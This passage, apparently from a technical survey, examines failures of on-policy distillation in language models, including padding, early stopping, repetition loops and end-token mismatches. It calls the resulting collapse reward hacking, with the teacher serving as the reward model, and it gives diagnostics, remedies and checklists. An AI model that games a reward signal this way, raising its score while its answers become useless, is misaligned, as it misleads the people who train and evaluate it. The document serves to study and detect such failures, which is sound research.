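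A student can also raise its average score per token by stopping early, because openings that restate the question usually score well and the risky steps come later. If the first 20 tokens average +0.05 and the next 480 average −0.2, the full answer averages −0.19, so the student would score higher by stopping after the first 20.

This second calculation leaves out the score of the end-of-text token. If the teacher assigns that token a probability of one in a million after the opening and the student assigns it 0.9, the token's advantage is −13.7, and the average for the short answer falls to −0.60. With the average, stopping early raises the score only if the teacher assigns the end-of-text token a probability above about 0.6% in this example. With the sum, stopping early raises the score even at one in a million, because the short answer totals −12.7 and the full one −95. Replacing the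 average with the sum would remove the reward for padding but strengthen the reward for stopping early.

Wang and colleagues observed both failures with Qwen3 models on mathematics. The teachers had been trained with GRPO, and answers were limited to 16,384 tokens. When Qwen3 1.7B learned from a 4B teacher, its answers grew longer until they reached the limit. Many then ended without a final answer, so accuracy collapsed while the average advantage kept rising. In the other run, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B learned from a 1.7B teacher. The student's answers also grew longer at first, but late in training it wrote only a short, safe opening and stopped. The average advantage was again high.

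The average explains why the training curves looked healthy, but it doesn't fully explain why the student changed. Wang and colleagues' update multiplies each token's gradient by that token's own advantage, so a filler token is not reinforced for diluting an earlier mistake. Padding can still weaken the correction of bad reasoning. If the code divides an answer's loss by its length, each of the 500 faulty tokens in the example has one sixteenth of the weight it would have without padding. But something else must make the student write more filler.

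### Clipping and compressing the scores

Wang and colleagues tested two repairs that limit extreme advantages. Hard clipping replaces any advantage outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Log compression replaces an advantage A with

sign(A) · log(1 + |A|)

which hardly changes small values but turns −10 into −2.4. Compression keeps the order of the scores, whereas clipping gives all scores beyond the limit the same value.

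Both repairs can reduce the gain from padding, though neither removes the dependence on length. Suppose 30 tokens with an advantage of −10 each account for the whole sum of −300 in the example. After compression, the faulty reasoning averages −0.14, and padding raises that average by 0.12 instead of 0.54.

The table shows the average score of the Qwen3 1.7B base student on seven mathematics benchmarks. The student started at 4.5%, and direct reinforcement learning raised its score to 22.4%.

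| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Ordinary distillation (%) | Clipping (%) | Log compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B after GRPO | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3 4B after GRPO | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Compression worked better with the small teacher, while clipping worked better with the large one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a much stronger teacher mixes real evidence of correctness with extreme scores that mostly reflect how it differs from the student, and that clipping discards more of those extreme scores. Clipping also shortened the answers in the run with the 4B teacher.

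These gains are modest for repairs meant to stop a collapse. The 28.1% score for ordinary distillation is also hard to reconcile with a run that ended in tiny, useless answers, so it may come from a checkpoint before the collapse. For the pair that showed the worst padding, Wang and colleagues report 45.2% on AIME 2024 with clipping but give no score for ordinary distillation. They instead compare the result with published methods that used a 30B teacher, the best of which reached 37.3%. This suggests that clipping works well with a 4B teacher, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to clipping.

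### How repetition creates false agreement

Repeated text is filler that incurs an especially small penalty. Language models learn that a phrase repeated several times in a row will probably appear again. The teacher has learned this as well as the student, so once the student starts a loop, the teacher predicts more of it.

Yu and colleagues studied such loops while distilling Qwen3 8B into the base version of Qwen3 1.7B. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. In one answer, the student correctly found an oscillator's resonant frequency, then invented and answered 149 more questions, adding "I hope it is correct" each time. Its final answer was no longer the one requested.

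To measure the teacher's response, the researchers took the repeating unit from naturally occurring loops, built texts with different numbers of copies, and compared both models' predictions for the same next tokens. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL divergence between the models 63-fold. The teacher also became more certain of its predictions. In one example, where the student kept repeating "You are a helpful assistant", both models ranked the same token as most likely at every position, and the median divergence fell to 0.0004.

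Most of the penalty for a loop therefore falls on its first few tokens. If the teacher gives the opening token a probability of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.30, the advantage is −3.4. Another 6,000 tokens at −0.0004 each add −2.4. The average per token over the whole loop is about −0.001, much better than for ordinary reasoning.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues cut off looping answers 200 tokens after the loop began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop 93% of the time. The test used the teacher's most likely token at each step, which probably overstates the effect. A teacher that has a 1% chance of leaving a loop at each token would never leave under this rule, but with ordinary sampling it would leave within 256 tokens about 92% of the time.

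The teacher and student can also falsely agree when an answer doesn't loop. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe answers that go wrong partway through, after which the teacher predicts the same faulty continuation as the student. They split answers into the parts before, during and after a long stretch of low KL. Gradients from the part before the stretch lined up best with the main direction in which training changed the model. Those from the later parts lined up much less, even after the KL had risen again.

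The remedy, KAT, stops generating an answer once the KL has stayed low over several consecutive windows of tokens. With Qwen3 8B as the teacher and two smaller Qwen3 students, KAT raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 30.3% to 31.1% and cut the average training answer from 1,480 tokens to 596. Low KL can also mean that the student is right and the teacher agrees, and KAT does not distinguish the two cases. It sets its threshold so that a chosen share of recent answers, 70% in one setting, falls below it at least once. The finding that over 60% of answers contain a low-KL stretch used the same kind of threshold, so it is weak evidence of how often the teacher wrongly agrees.

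### Training on disagreement

Yu and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, trains only on the positions where student and teacher disagree most, which excludes most of the positions in a loop. It treats the two directions of disagreement differently.

When the student gives a sampled token far more probability than the teacher does, the ordinary advantage can be hugely negative. The most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the gradient in Yu and colleagues' ordinary run. TIDE replaces a negative advantage A with

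2 · (exp(A/2) − 1)

This is close to A when A is small, and it never falls below −2. An advantage of −0.1 stays at about −0.1, while −10 becomes −1.99.

The opposite problem is a token that the teacher favours and the student almost never samples. Ordinary distillation scores only sampled tokens, so it can hardly teach such a token at all. Yu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher's favourite token was outside the student's top 16. The student's median probability for it was 0.0002, and in 95.5% of cases, four samples had less than a 1% chance of including it. TIDE therefore takes the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities p̄(v) to add up to one, and trains the student directly with the loss

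−Σ p̄(v) · log πθ(v)

Each part of TIDE applies to the 20% of positions where its kind of disagreement is largest. The table gives averages over nine mathematics benchmarks for the Qwen3 1.7B base student.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 13,465 |
| Ordinary distillation | 6.9 | 22,395 |
| Largest negative advantages only, unchanged | 14.6 | 29,655 |
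| Largest negative advantages only, bounded | 18.6 | 23,600 |
| Teacher's top tokens only | 18.3 | 13,900 |
| TIDE | 20.3 | 7,294 |
| GRPO, without a teacher | 16.3 | 5,261 |

Ordinary distillation left 65.5% of answers without a readable final answer, compared with 5.4% for TIDE. But higher accuracy did not always come with less looping. Training only on the largest negative advantages doubled accuracy while making answers even longer. Cutting the weight of the top-token loss to a quarter left TIDE's accuracy at 20.1%, but the average length rose to 26,900 tokens and about 42% of answers lacked a final answer. Most of the reduction in endless answers seems to come from the top-token loss.

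As a check, Yu and colleagues trained on only the 60% of positions with the least disagreement, which raised accuracy only to 7.2%. With a closely matched pair of 1.5B models, the same test raised accuracy from 37.1% to 42.2%, so agreement between the models is sometimes informative. TIDE added little for that pair. It scored 46.7%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary distillation, and the two methods produced answers of similar length.

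### Going on after the answer

A student sometimes keeps writing after it reaches an answer. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a run that trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematics and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The mathematics teacher was OpenThinker3 7B, a reasoning model built on the same Qwen model. After the student had effectively solved a problem, the teacher still gave high probability to connecting words such as "implies" and to another round of checking. The student's text then moved on to repetitions of "wait", strings of punctuation and malformed text in another language, and the teacher also gave many of those tokens high probability.

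Part of this may be faithful imitation, since Fu and colleagues note that the teacher itself tends to write this way. They name three causes for the rest:

- Most sampled tokens receive a negative score. The few positive ones then have a large influence, and these are often fillers or short continuations that add little to the answer.
- The teacher's scores become unreliable on text that is common for the student but rare for the teacher. The gaps between the two models' log-probabilities also spread more widely late in long answers.
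- The models may divide the same text into different tokens. If the student writes a reasoning tag in three pieces and the teacher expects three other pieces, the student gets a penalty for writing exactly the right text. Markers that end an answer can have the same problem.

Their main fix compares the models on the 32 tokens to which the teacher gives the highest probability at each position, instead of on the one sampled token. It rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one within this set and minimises the reverse KL between them. A second fix keeps the student from sampling very unlikely tokens by restricting sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. A third leaves troublesome special tokens out of the loss.

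Rescaling hides how much probability the student puts outside the tokens being compared. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.3 and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.1, the rescaled probabilities are identical and the loss on this pair is zero, although the student puts 70% of its probability elsewhere. Yu and colleagues leave the student's probabilities unscaled for this reason, but Fu and colleagues found that training collapsed without rescaling. The two losses use opposite directions of KL, so the findings don't directly conflict. Restricted sampling may also make it less harmful to ignore the probability on other tokens.

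The mathematics scores in the table are averages over five benchmarks. The untrained student scored 28.2% on mathematics and 21.9% on ALFWorld. Both versions of the top-token comparison include restricted sampling.

| Training | Mathematics, trained alone (%) | Mathematics, trained with ALFWorld (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 36.4 | 34.8 | 90.6 |
| Ordinary, special tokens left out | 40.7 | 36.6 | 93.8 |
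| Top-token comparison | 41.7 | 41.7 | 95.3 |
| Top-token comparison, special tokens left out | 41.5 | 38.6 | 97.7 |

The headline gain of 19.8% is the relative rise from 34.8% to 41.7% in the mixed run. When the student trained only on mathematics, leaving out the special tokens alone produced 4.3 points of the 5.3-point gain. A mismatch in notation may therefore have contributed more to the problem than any weakness in the teacher's judgement.

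Chance also has a large effect on these averages. Ordinary distillation solved 10.0% of AIME 2024 problems in the single attempt that the table counts, but 20.4% on average over 32 attempts. Using the second figure reduces the top-token comparison's lead from 5.3 points to 3.2. Over 32 attempts, the top-token comparison beat ordinary distillation only when combined with restricted sampling, scoring 23.6% with it and 17.7% without it.

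### What makes loops grow

Yu and colleagues describe looping as a way for the student to steer the teacher. Repetitive text creates a context in which the teacher's predictions match the student's. Training would reward this strategy only if the token that opens a loop got credit for the agreement on later tokens, as it would under the full gradient of reverse KL. In the earlier example, opening the loop scores −3.4 and the next 6,000 tokens total −2.4, while 6,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning at −0.02 each would total −120.

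The common update, which Yu and colleagues also use, gives the opening token only its own score of −3.4, so training makes that token less likely. Fu and colleagues defend this shortcut because later scores add a lot of noise. In their worst-case bounds, the variance of the gradient grows with the square of the answer's length when each token is credited only with its own score, and with the fourth power when it is also credited with all later scores. An answer ten times as long could have 100 times the variance under the first rule and 10,000 times under the second. The shortcut makes training more stable, but it does not explain why loops grow.

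One explanation that doesn't require the student to plan ahead is that it imitates the teacher inside the loop. Suppose that, after several repetitions, the student gives each token that continues the loop a probability of 0.95, and the teacher gives it 0.99.

| | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Teacher advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the loop | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| Leave the loop | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |

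The average advantage must still be negative, but the student gets a small reward for every token that continues the loop and a large penalty for every exit. If it learns to match the teacher, its loops run for about 100 more tokens on average instead of 20. Some answers that would have repeated a phrase briefly then become full loops, which may explain part of the increase in full loops.

Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *Demystifying OPD* that fit this explanation. They distilled 7B teachers into Qwen2.5-Math students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In all three teacher–student pairs, training went well at first. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all answers began to hit the length limit and accuracy dropped sharply. Repeated tokens had higher advantages than other tokens throughout, but were too rare to matter before the collapse. Afterwards they made up about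 30% of all tokens, and their average advantage was four to nine times that of the rest. Cui and colleagues likewise found that long, repetitive answers receive high teacher advantages even before training.

Sampling then amplifies the effect, because a looping answer can contain ten times as many tokens as a normal one. It therefore supplies more of the next update, which favours more looping. Luo and colleagues interrupted this cycle by adding a complete worked solution for every prompt and penalising movement away from a reference model, such as the initial student. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.9% to 36.1% for the 1.5B student and from 43.8% to 47.6% for the 7B student. Some of the gain may come from the supervised training, since supervised fine-tuning alone reached 31.9% and 44.1%.

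A student may also loop because it can no longer stop. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found that base models and post-trained models often end their answers with different special tokens. If the student ends with its own token and the teacher expects another, distillation penalises the student for stopping, even in the right place. The student rarely learns to use the teacher's token instead, because it almost never samples that token. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave it a probability of about one in 100 billion. During distillation from Qwen3 4B, the student's probability of ending with its own token fell from roughly 0.8 to nearly zero. Many answers gave the correct result early and then filled the remaining space with repetition.

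Yang, Yu and colleagues also showed that this mismatch causes long answers. Adding the teacher's token to the list that stops generation made no difference. Summing the probabilities of all end tokens and scoring "stop" as a single choice brought answers much closer to the teacher's length for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 students, though Llama's answers stayed noticeably longer than its teacher's. The students' accuracy in mathematics did not consistently improve.

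Yu and colleagues' strongly mismatched pair and the run in which Wang and colleagues saw answers cut short both combine the same base student with a post-trained Qwen3 teacher. Yu and colleagues do not report correcting for different end tokens. TIDE's top-token loss can teach the student the teacher's end token even if the student has not sampled it. That could explain why this loss shortened answers so much, though nobody seems to have tested it.

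Immediate credit also omits some of the pressure to stop. Yang, Yu and colleagues proved that, compared with the full gradient, it gives the stop token's score a push that is too small by

p · C

where p is the student's probability of stopping and C is the expected divergence over the rest of the answer, counting it as zero if the student stops. If p = 0.1 and C = 20, the missing push is 2. This doesn't mean that immediate credit always makes stopping less likely, because the teacher's own preference for stopping may outweigh the difference. And if p is already almost zero, so is the missing push, so full credit would do little to restore a stop token that the student has lost.

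Mismatched end tokens do not explain every case. One student, an early checkpoint of the 7B model K2-Horizon, learned its teacher's end token, but later in training its answers grew longer again until almost all reached the limit. Scoring all end tokens together did not prevent this. Wang and colleagues' worst case of padding also involved a post-trained student, for which such a mismatch is less likely.

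Students can also collapse when training compares full next-token distributions, so scoring only one sampled token at a time is not the whole explanation. In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) trained the post-trained Qwen3 1.7B with a 4B teacher, comparing the two models' full distributions at every position. About 24 of 512 test answers reached the 4,096-token limit after two updates, 41 after four and 184 after eight. In an earlier run, most of the cut-off answers were endless self-corrections rather than exact loops. The training answers were generated before the first update, so reusing them may have contributed, but the collapse came after only two passes through them.

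### Why fresh answers helped in the T5 experiments

Sampling fresh answers from the student prevented teacher hacking in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments with T5 models. The failures above are consistent with that result. Fresh answers prevent the damage from reusing the same text, but they do not make the teacher's scores more reliable on text the teacher would never write. Once a student has begun to loop, its new answers will loop too.

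The T5 students were also less likely to reach such text. They had learned from the same oracle as their teachers, so they probably ended their answers in similar ways and at similar points. They mostly wrote summaries and translations, which leave little room for a long loop. In the 2026 experiments, distillation also tended to work when the student and teacher were similar at the start. Yu and colleagues' closely matched student gained almost nine points with ordinary distillation, and its answers became shorter. K2-Horizon students that started from later checkpoints, with end-token preferences closer to the teacher's, did not collapse in runs of 200 steps.

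The two lines of work also measure different things. Tiapkin and colleagues' golden measure depends on how probable the oracle's answers are under the student. If a student wrote normally half the time and looped the other half, each oracle answer would be half as likely, and the measure would rise by only log 2 (0.69). In the summarisation experiment, fresh answers improved it by about 4. Even frequent looping could therefore have gone unnoticed in the measure, though anyone reading the summaries would have seen it at once.

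## Checking whether a training run is being exploited

A student can raise its score under the teacher while its answers become useless, so a developer needs other measurements. Cui and colleagues looked for some by comparing a distillation run that worked with one that collapsed.

| | Healthy run | Collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | JustRL 1.5B | Qwen3 4B |
| Student | R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B, base version |
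| Training problems | The harder part of DeepMath-103K | OpenThoughts3 |
| Limit on answer length | 16,384 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

In the healthy run, the student learned from a further-trained copy of itself. Another group had already reported a failure with the second student-teacher pair, and Cui and colleagues reproduced that failure. Both runs lasted 100 rounds. In each round, the student wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, and a very weak KL penalty discouraged it from drifting away from its starting model. The pairs differ in several ways, so comparing them can show which measurements separate a good run from a bad one, but not which difference caused the collapse.

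### What the loss curves miss

The loss and the average teacher advantage levelled off smoothly in both runs, so we could not tell from these curves which run had failed. Each trained student's answers were also highly probable under its own starting model, so neither student had drifted into unfamiliar text. Answers to the same problem became more alike in both runs, though much more so in the collapsed one.

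He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, report a similar case from software engineering, where the student edits real code repositories. Their student GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model, became severely repetitive while its loss kept falling. The loss compared the two models on the K tokens that the student rated most likely at each position:

Σ p̄(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's, and p̄ is p rescaled to add up to one over the K tokens. If the student matches the teacher exactly, the loss is zero. Suppose the student moves a tenth of the probability of each of the K tokens to tokens outside the set. Every ratio p/q becomes 0.9, and the loss falls to log 0.9 = −0.11. The student now has a lower loss than a perfect copy of the teacher, because the loss doesn't count the probability moved outside the set. He et al. consider this a possible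 but unproven cause of the repetition. Training on the ordinary advantage of each sampled token stayed stable.

### Measuring the answers themselves

The two runs look completely different when you measure the text. Cui and colleagues tested each model on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Cut off at the limit (%) | Severe repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
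| Healthy run: teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Student before training | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Student after training | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Collapsed run: teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Almost every answer from the collapsed student hit the length limit, compared with 2.1% of its teacher's. A student's rate means little without its teacher's, because the healthy student was also cut off more often after training than before, but only slightly more often than its teacher.

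A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the collapse, because accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. An average that also includes AMC 2023, an easier competition, rose sevenfold, from 1.4% to 10.2%.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) splits accuracy into the share of answers that state a final result and the accuracy of those answers. It separately counts how often the student finishes its reasoning. In one run, Qwen3 8B taught a 0.6B student to reason at length. The student's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.6 points because its stated results were right more often, even though the share of answers that stated any result fell by 25 points. The student finished its reasoning in 58% of training answers during the first five steps but in only 11% during the next five, so checking every 20 or 50 steps could easily miss the moment when a run goes wrong.

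*SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that cut-off and repetitive answers also increased with two larger students, Intern-S2-Preview and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the second of which has 35 billion parameters. Intern-S2-Preview still improved modestly on its tasks.

### The selection gap

Counting loops and cut-off answers catches only the failures that a developer thought to look for. Cui and colleagues also measured how strongly the student had taken on the teacher's preferences, whatever those were. They call the result the selection gap and compute it in four steps:

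1. Sample answers from the student before training and rank them by average teacher advantage.
2. Keep the 10% that the teacher prefers most and the 10% it prefers least.
3. At a later checkpoint, compute how much the negative log-probability of each kept answer has changed under the student.
4. Subtract the average change for the most-preferred answers from the average change for the least-preferred ones.

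The gap is zero at the start of training. Suppose that, by a later checkpoint, the average negative log-probability has risen by 0.10 for the least-preferred answers and by 0.03 for the most-preferred ones. The gap is then 0.07, as in the healthy run. In the collapsed run, it reached about 26.

This large gap suggests that the collapsed student had learned to favour the answers its teacher scored highly, rather than drifting at random. Because its answers also got worse, Cui and colleagues describe the collapse as reward hacking, with the teacher as the reward model.

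However, the gap does not distinguish good preferences from bad ones, since a student that quickly learned good preferences would also have a large gap. Some of the 26 may come from the student narrowing to one kind of text, which makes most other text less probable. Two runs with different students are not enough to set a threshold, so a fast-growing gap is mainly a reason to read the answers the teacher prefers.

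### Sorting the student's answers before training

A developer can read those answers before the first update. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by average teacher advantage, split them into ten equal groups, and compared accuracy, length and repetition across the groups.

For the healthy pair, accuracy rose from the lowest group to the highest, and length fell towards the teacher's average. For the other pair, accuracy stayed near zero in the top group, while length, cut-offs and repetition all increased. One top-group answer consists almost entirely of the fragment "T 10", repeated more than 2,000 times until it reached the length limit. Another repeats a meaningless string 2,154 times but stops on its own after 6,465 tokens, so a count of cut-off answers would not have included it.

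The Qwen3 4B teacher almost never writes text like this, so the quality of its own answers is poor evidence of how it will score a student's bad ones. Choosing a larger teacher did not solve the problem, because Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B-A3B had similar preferences when Cui and colleagues used them as teachers. In these runs every answer had the same weight in the loss regardless of length, so the collapse did not depend on long answers contributing more tokens to each update.

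Wang and colleagues reduce a similar check to one number, which they call informativeness:

average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of incorrect answers

Negative informativeness means that the teacher scores the student's wrong answers higher than its right ones. With Qwen3 1.7B base as the student, informativeness stayed negative for a 4B teacher trained with GRPO, and the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 remained near 2%. Informativeness also started negative for a 1.7B teacher trained with GRPO, but it rose above zero during training, and that teacher produced the best student of the four compared. A poor value before training therefore justifies a short trial run rather than immediate rejection of the teacher. The check also needs problems that the student sometimes solves, because a student that gets 0.2% of AIME problems right gives too few correct answers to average.

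*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to choose between two teachers. Its score compares how strongly each teacher favours the student's correct answers over its incorrect ones. In 148 of 177 comparisons, the score picked the teacher that later produced the better student.

Some disagreement between the teacher's advantages and correctness seems to do no harm. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked the advantages on final-answer tokens, which should be positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The sign was wrong in 30.6% of cases for a 4B teacher and 50.6% for a 235B teacher. Yet a Qwen3 1.7B student trained only on the answers whose advantages had the wrong sign improved about as much as one trained on everything. A teacher that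 favours loops is therefore a more serious warning than one that often gives final answers advantages of the wrong sign.

### Testing the diagnosis

If the collapse came from rewarding bad answers, removing those answers from training should help. Cui and colleagues tested this by masking the loss on answers that reached the length limit, so these answers no longer changed the student. The table gives the average accuracy of the Qwen3 1.7B base student on AMC 2023 and three years of AIME.

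| Teacher | Without masking (%) | With masking (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10.16 | 13.24 | +3.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.41 | 10.92 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 10.49 | 13.07 | +2.58 |

With the 4B teacher, the masked run at first resembled the ordinary one because there were few bad answers to remove. As bad answers accumulated, the masked run recovered and the ordinary one collapsed. Both runs used the same teacher, data and training settings, so this difference supports the diagnosis.

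The gains in accuracy are less certain. Each score comes from four answers per problem, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance, and the student of the 8B teacher got slightly worse on two of the three AIME sets. Masking also wastes computation, because the student in the 4B run had to generate every answer but only about 10% of them still contributed to training. A mask based on the length limit would also miss loops that end on their own. Cui and colleagues' appendix describes the masked answers as "truncated or failed" without defining "failed", so the mask may have removed more than cut-off answers.

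In the second intervention, Cui and colleagues started the student from a version of the base model that another group had fine-tuned on example answers. This student rarely wrote the long, repetitive answers that the teacher favoured, and it never collapsed. Its final average was 16.38%, 6.22 points above the ordinary run. But it began with higher accuracy, so the difference does not measure how much the collapse lowered the ordinary run's score.

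Yang, Yu and colleagues found mismatched end tokens in this same pair of models, a rival explanation that Cui and colleagues do not discuss. The warm-up fits both explanations, because fine-tuning could also have taught the student the teacher's end token. The recovery under masking is harder to explain by the mismatch, because the answers that remain are mostly ones the student ended itself, and these contain the end token that the teacher penalises. This suggests that end tokens were not the whole cause, but nobody seems to have tested the two explanations together.

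### Whether a gain is a new ability

Even a healthy run raises the question of what the student has gained. It may solve problems that were previously out of reach, or it may only solve more reliably the ones it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

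pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k mostly depends on how many problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of the 90 AIME problems. They compared the student before and after training in the healthy run, where JustRL was the teacher, and in a second successful run, where DeepScaleR 1.5B was. Training raised the success rate on most problems the student could already solve, by an average of 22.6 points with JustRL and 14.7 with DeepScaleR. The untrained student caught up as k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, grew.

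In ten cases, five per teacher, only the trained student had found a correct answer. For each of these problems, Cui and colleagues drew another 768 answers from the untrained student and checked the disputed solutions by hand. The extra answers included a solution in seven cases. In two more, the untrained student had already produced a valid solution that the automatic checker had missed. In the last, the trained student had reached the right number by invalid reasoning, so no problem remained that only a trained student could solve. In total, the untrained student solved 73 problems, while the student trained with JustRL as its teacher solved 65 and the one trained with DeepScaleR solved 63.

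Only the untrained student received extra attempts, and its total combines what both audits found, so these totals do not show that training left the student unable to solve eight or ten problems it could solve before. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this design overstates the difference. They were testing whether training had enabled the student to solve new problems, and a single surviving case would have supported that claim.

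The test was also unlikely to find new abilities. Both teachers were made by applying reinforcement learning to the untrained student, so they may have had few to pass on. Lucky guesses could also hide new abilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that pass@k at large k does not separate ability from chance when the answers are numbers from a small range. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The manual checks covered only the disputed problems, not all 73. An AI judge would not be a safe way to check the rest, because *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that judges accepted solutions almost as often after the researchers had corrupted the reasoning.

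Other experiments show that the result depends on the task. Ge and colleagues tested eight teacher–student pairs with up to 1,024 answers per problem. For the JustRL pair, average pass@1,024 on mathematics fell from 87.5% to 85.0%, which agrees with Cui and colleagues. But all four pairs tested on code and factual questions were still 7 to 18 points ahead at the largest number of samples.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, controlled what the student knew by teaching four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters a set of random lookup tables and how to apply them one after another. The models then almost always failed when a calculation had branches. After distillation from a teacher that could handle branches, they solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that neither the student nor the teacher had trained on. A control group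 that learned from an unchanged copy of the student solved 0.7%. Distillation can therefore build a skill that the student almost completely lacked, although it may only have made rare successes common, since one of the students already solved 1.8% of these problems before distillation. The students learned few new facts, correctly answering only 13.1% of questions about tables that only the teacher knew.

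A real gain may also have little to do with the teacher. Ding and Zhang trained Qwen3 1.7B without a teacher by giving a fixed advantage of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability. It improved on AIME 2024 about as much as it did with a 4B teacher. Its answers also grew to about 12,000 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. A developer who wants to attribute a gain to the teacher should include a control run like this.

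### A checklist for DPO

In the checklists, ground truth means verified answers, human preference labels or the verdicts of a trusted judge. Standard DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so a developer has to sample them from each checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts.

| Step | Check | Warning sign | Ground truth needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training | Compute how similarly the model represents the two answers in each pair (the CHES score) | Many high scores, especially in safety data | No |
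| 2. Before training | Store the SFT model and a set of its answers | None; later checks need this baseline | No |
| 3. During training | Compare answer length, cut-offs and repetition with the SFT model's | A rapid rise in any of them | No |
| 4. During training | Measure KL divergence from the original SFT model | It keeps growing while the answers do not improve; falling log-probabilities of preferred answers are normal on their own | No, except to judge the answers |
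| 5. During training | Rank held-out pairs by implicit reward and by the policy's own probabilities | The implicit reward improves and the policy's ranking barely moves | Yes |
| 6. At several checkpoints | Compare answers with the SFT model's for quality | The win rate peaks and then falls | Yes |
| 7. Before release | Test abilities outside the preference data, such as mathematics and refusals | A score below the SFT model's | Yes |

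### A checklist for distillation

The first check should use the models' actual probabilities. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 list the same end tokens in their settings but assign more probability to different ones.

| Step | Check | Warning sign | Ground truth needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before training | Compare the end tokens that student and teacher favour where sampled answers finish | They favour different tokens | No |
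| 2. Before training | Sort the student's answers into ten groups by teacher advantage | The top group is long or repetitive, or no more accurate than the rest | Only for accuracy |
| 3. Every few steps | Compare length, cut-offs and repetition with the teacher's and the untrained student's | Any of them moves well beyond both | No |
| 4. Every few steps | Count answers that state a final result, and score those that do | Fewer answers state a result, even if overall accuracy rises | Only for scoring |
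| 5. At each checkpoint | Compute the selection gap | It grows quickly, and the preferred answers are poor | Only to judge the answers |
| 6. At each checkpoint, with stored answers | Plot the distance from the teacher on logarithmic axes | The curve bends away from a straight line | No |
| 7. At several checkpoints | Measure accuracy on held-out problems | It falls while the teacher advantage rises | Yes |
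| 8. After training | Compare pass@k before and after, with equal extra sampling for both models, and read the disputed solutions | The gain disappears at large k, which rules out a claim of new ability but not a useful gain | Yes |
| 9. After training | Repeat the run with a fixed negative advantage and no teacher | The control improves as much | Yes |

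## Preventing exploitation through the student's start, the teacher and outside rewards

Checks during training can stop a bad run, but only after the run has used some compute. A better match between student and teacher makes failure less likely from the first update. If a program can check the answers, the developer can also add a reward that does not depend on the teacher.

### Two conditions for a useful teacher

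Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, argue that a teacher's benchmark score poorly predicts how much a student will learn from it. They propose that successful distillation requires the two models to have compatible "thinking patterns", which in practice means that they assign high probability to similar tokens when continuing the student's text. The teacher also needs abilities that the student did not already get from its own training. The experiments cover only mathematics, with students of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and teachers of up to 14 billion.

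Li and colleagues measure compatibility with the overlap ratio. At each position in a student's answer, they list the 16 tokens to which each model gives the highest probability and compute the share that appears in both lists. If 12 tokens are in both lists, the overlap is 75%.

In one experiment, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B learned separately from two 4B teachers with broadly similar scores. One was the standard post-trained Qwen3 4B with its thinking mode off, and the other was the base version of Qwen3 4B after GRPO. The GRPO-trained teacher overlapped more with the student at the start and produced the better student. The standard teacher's overlap with its student caught up later, but that student remained less accurate.

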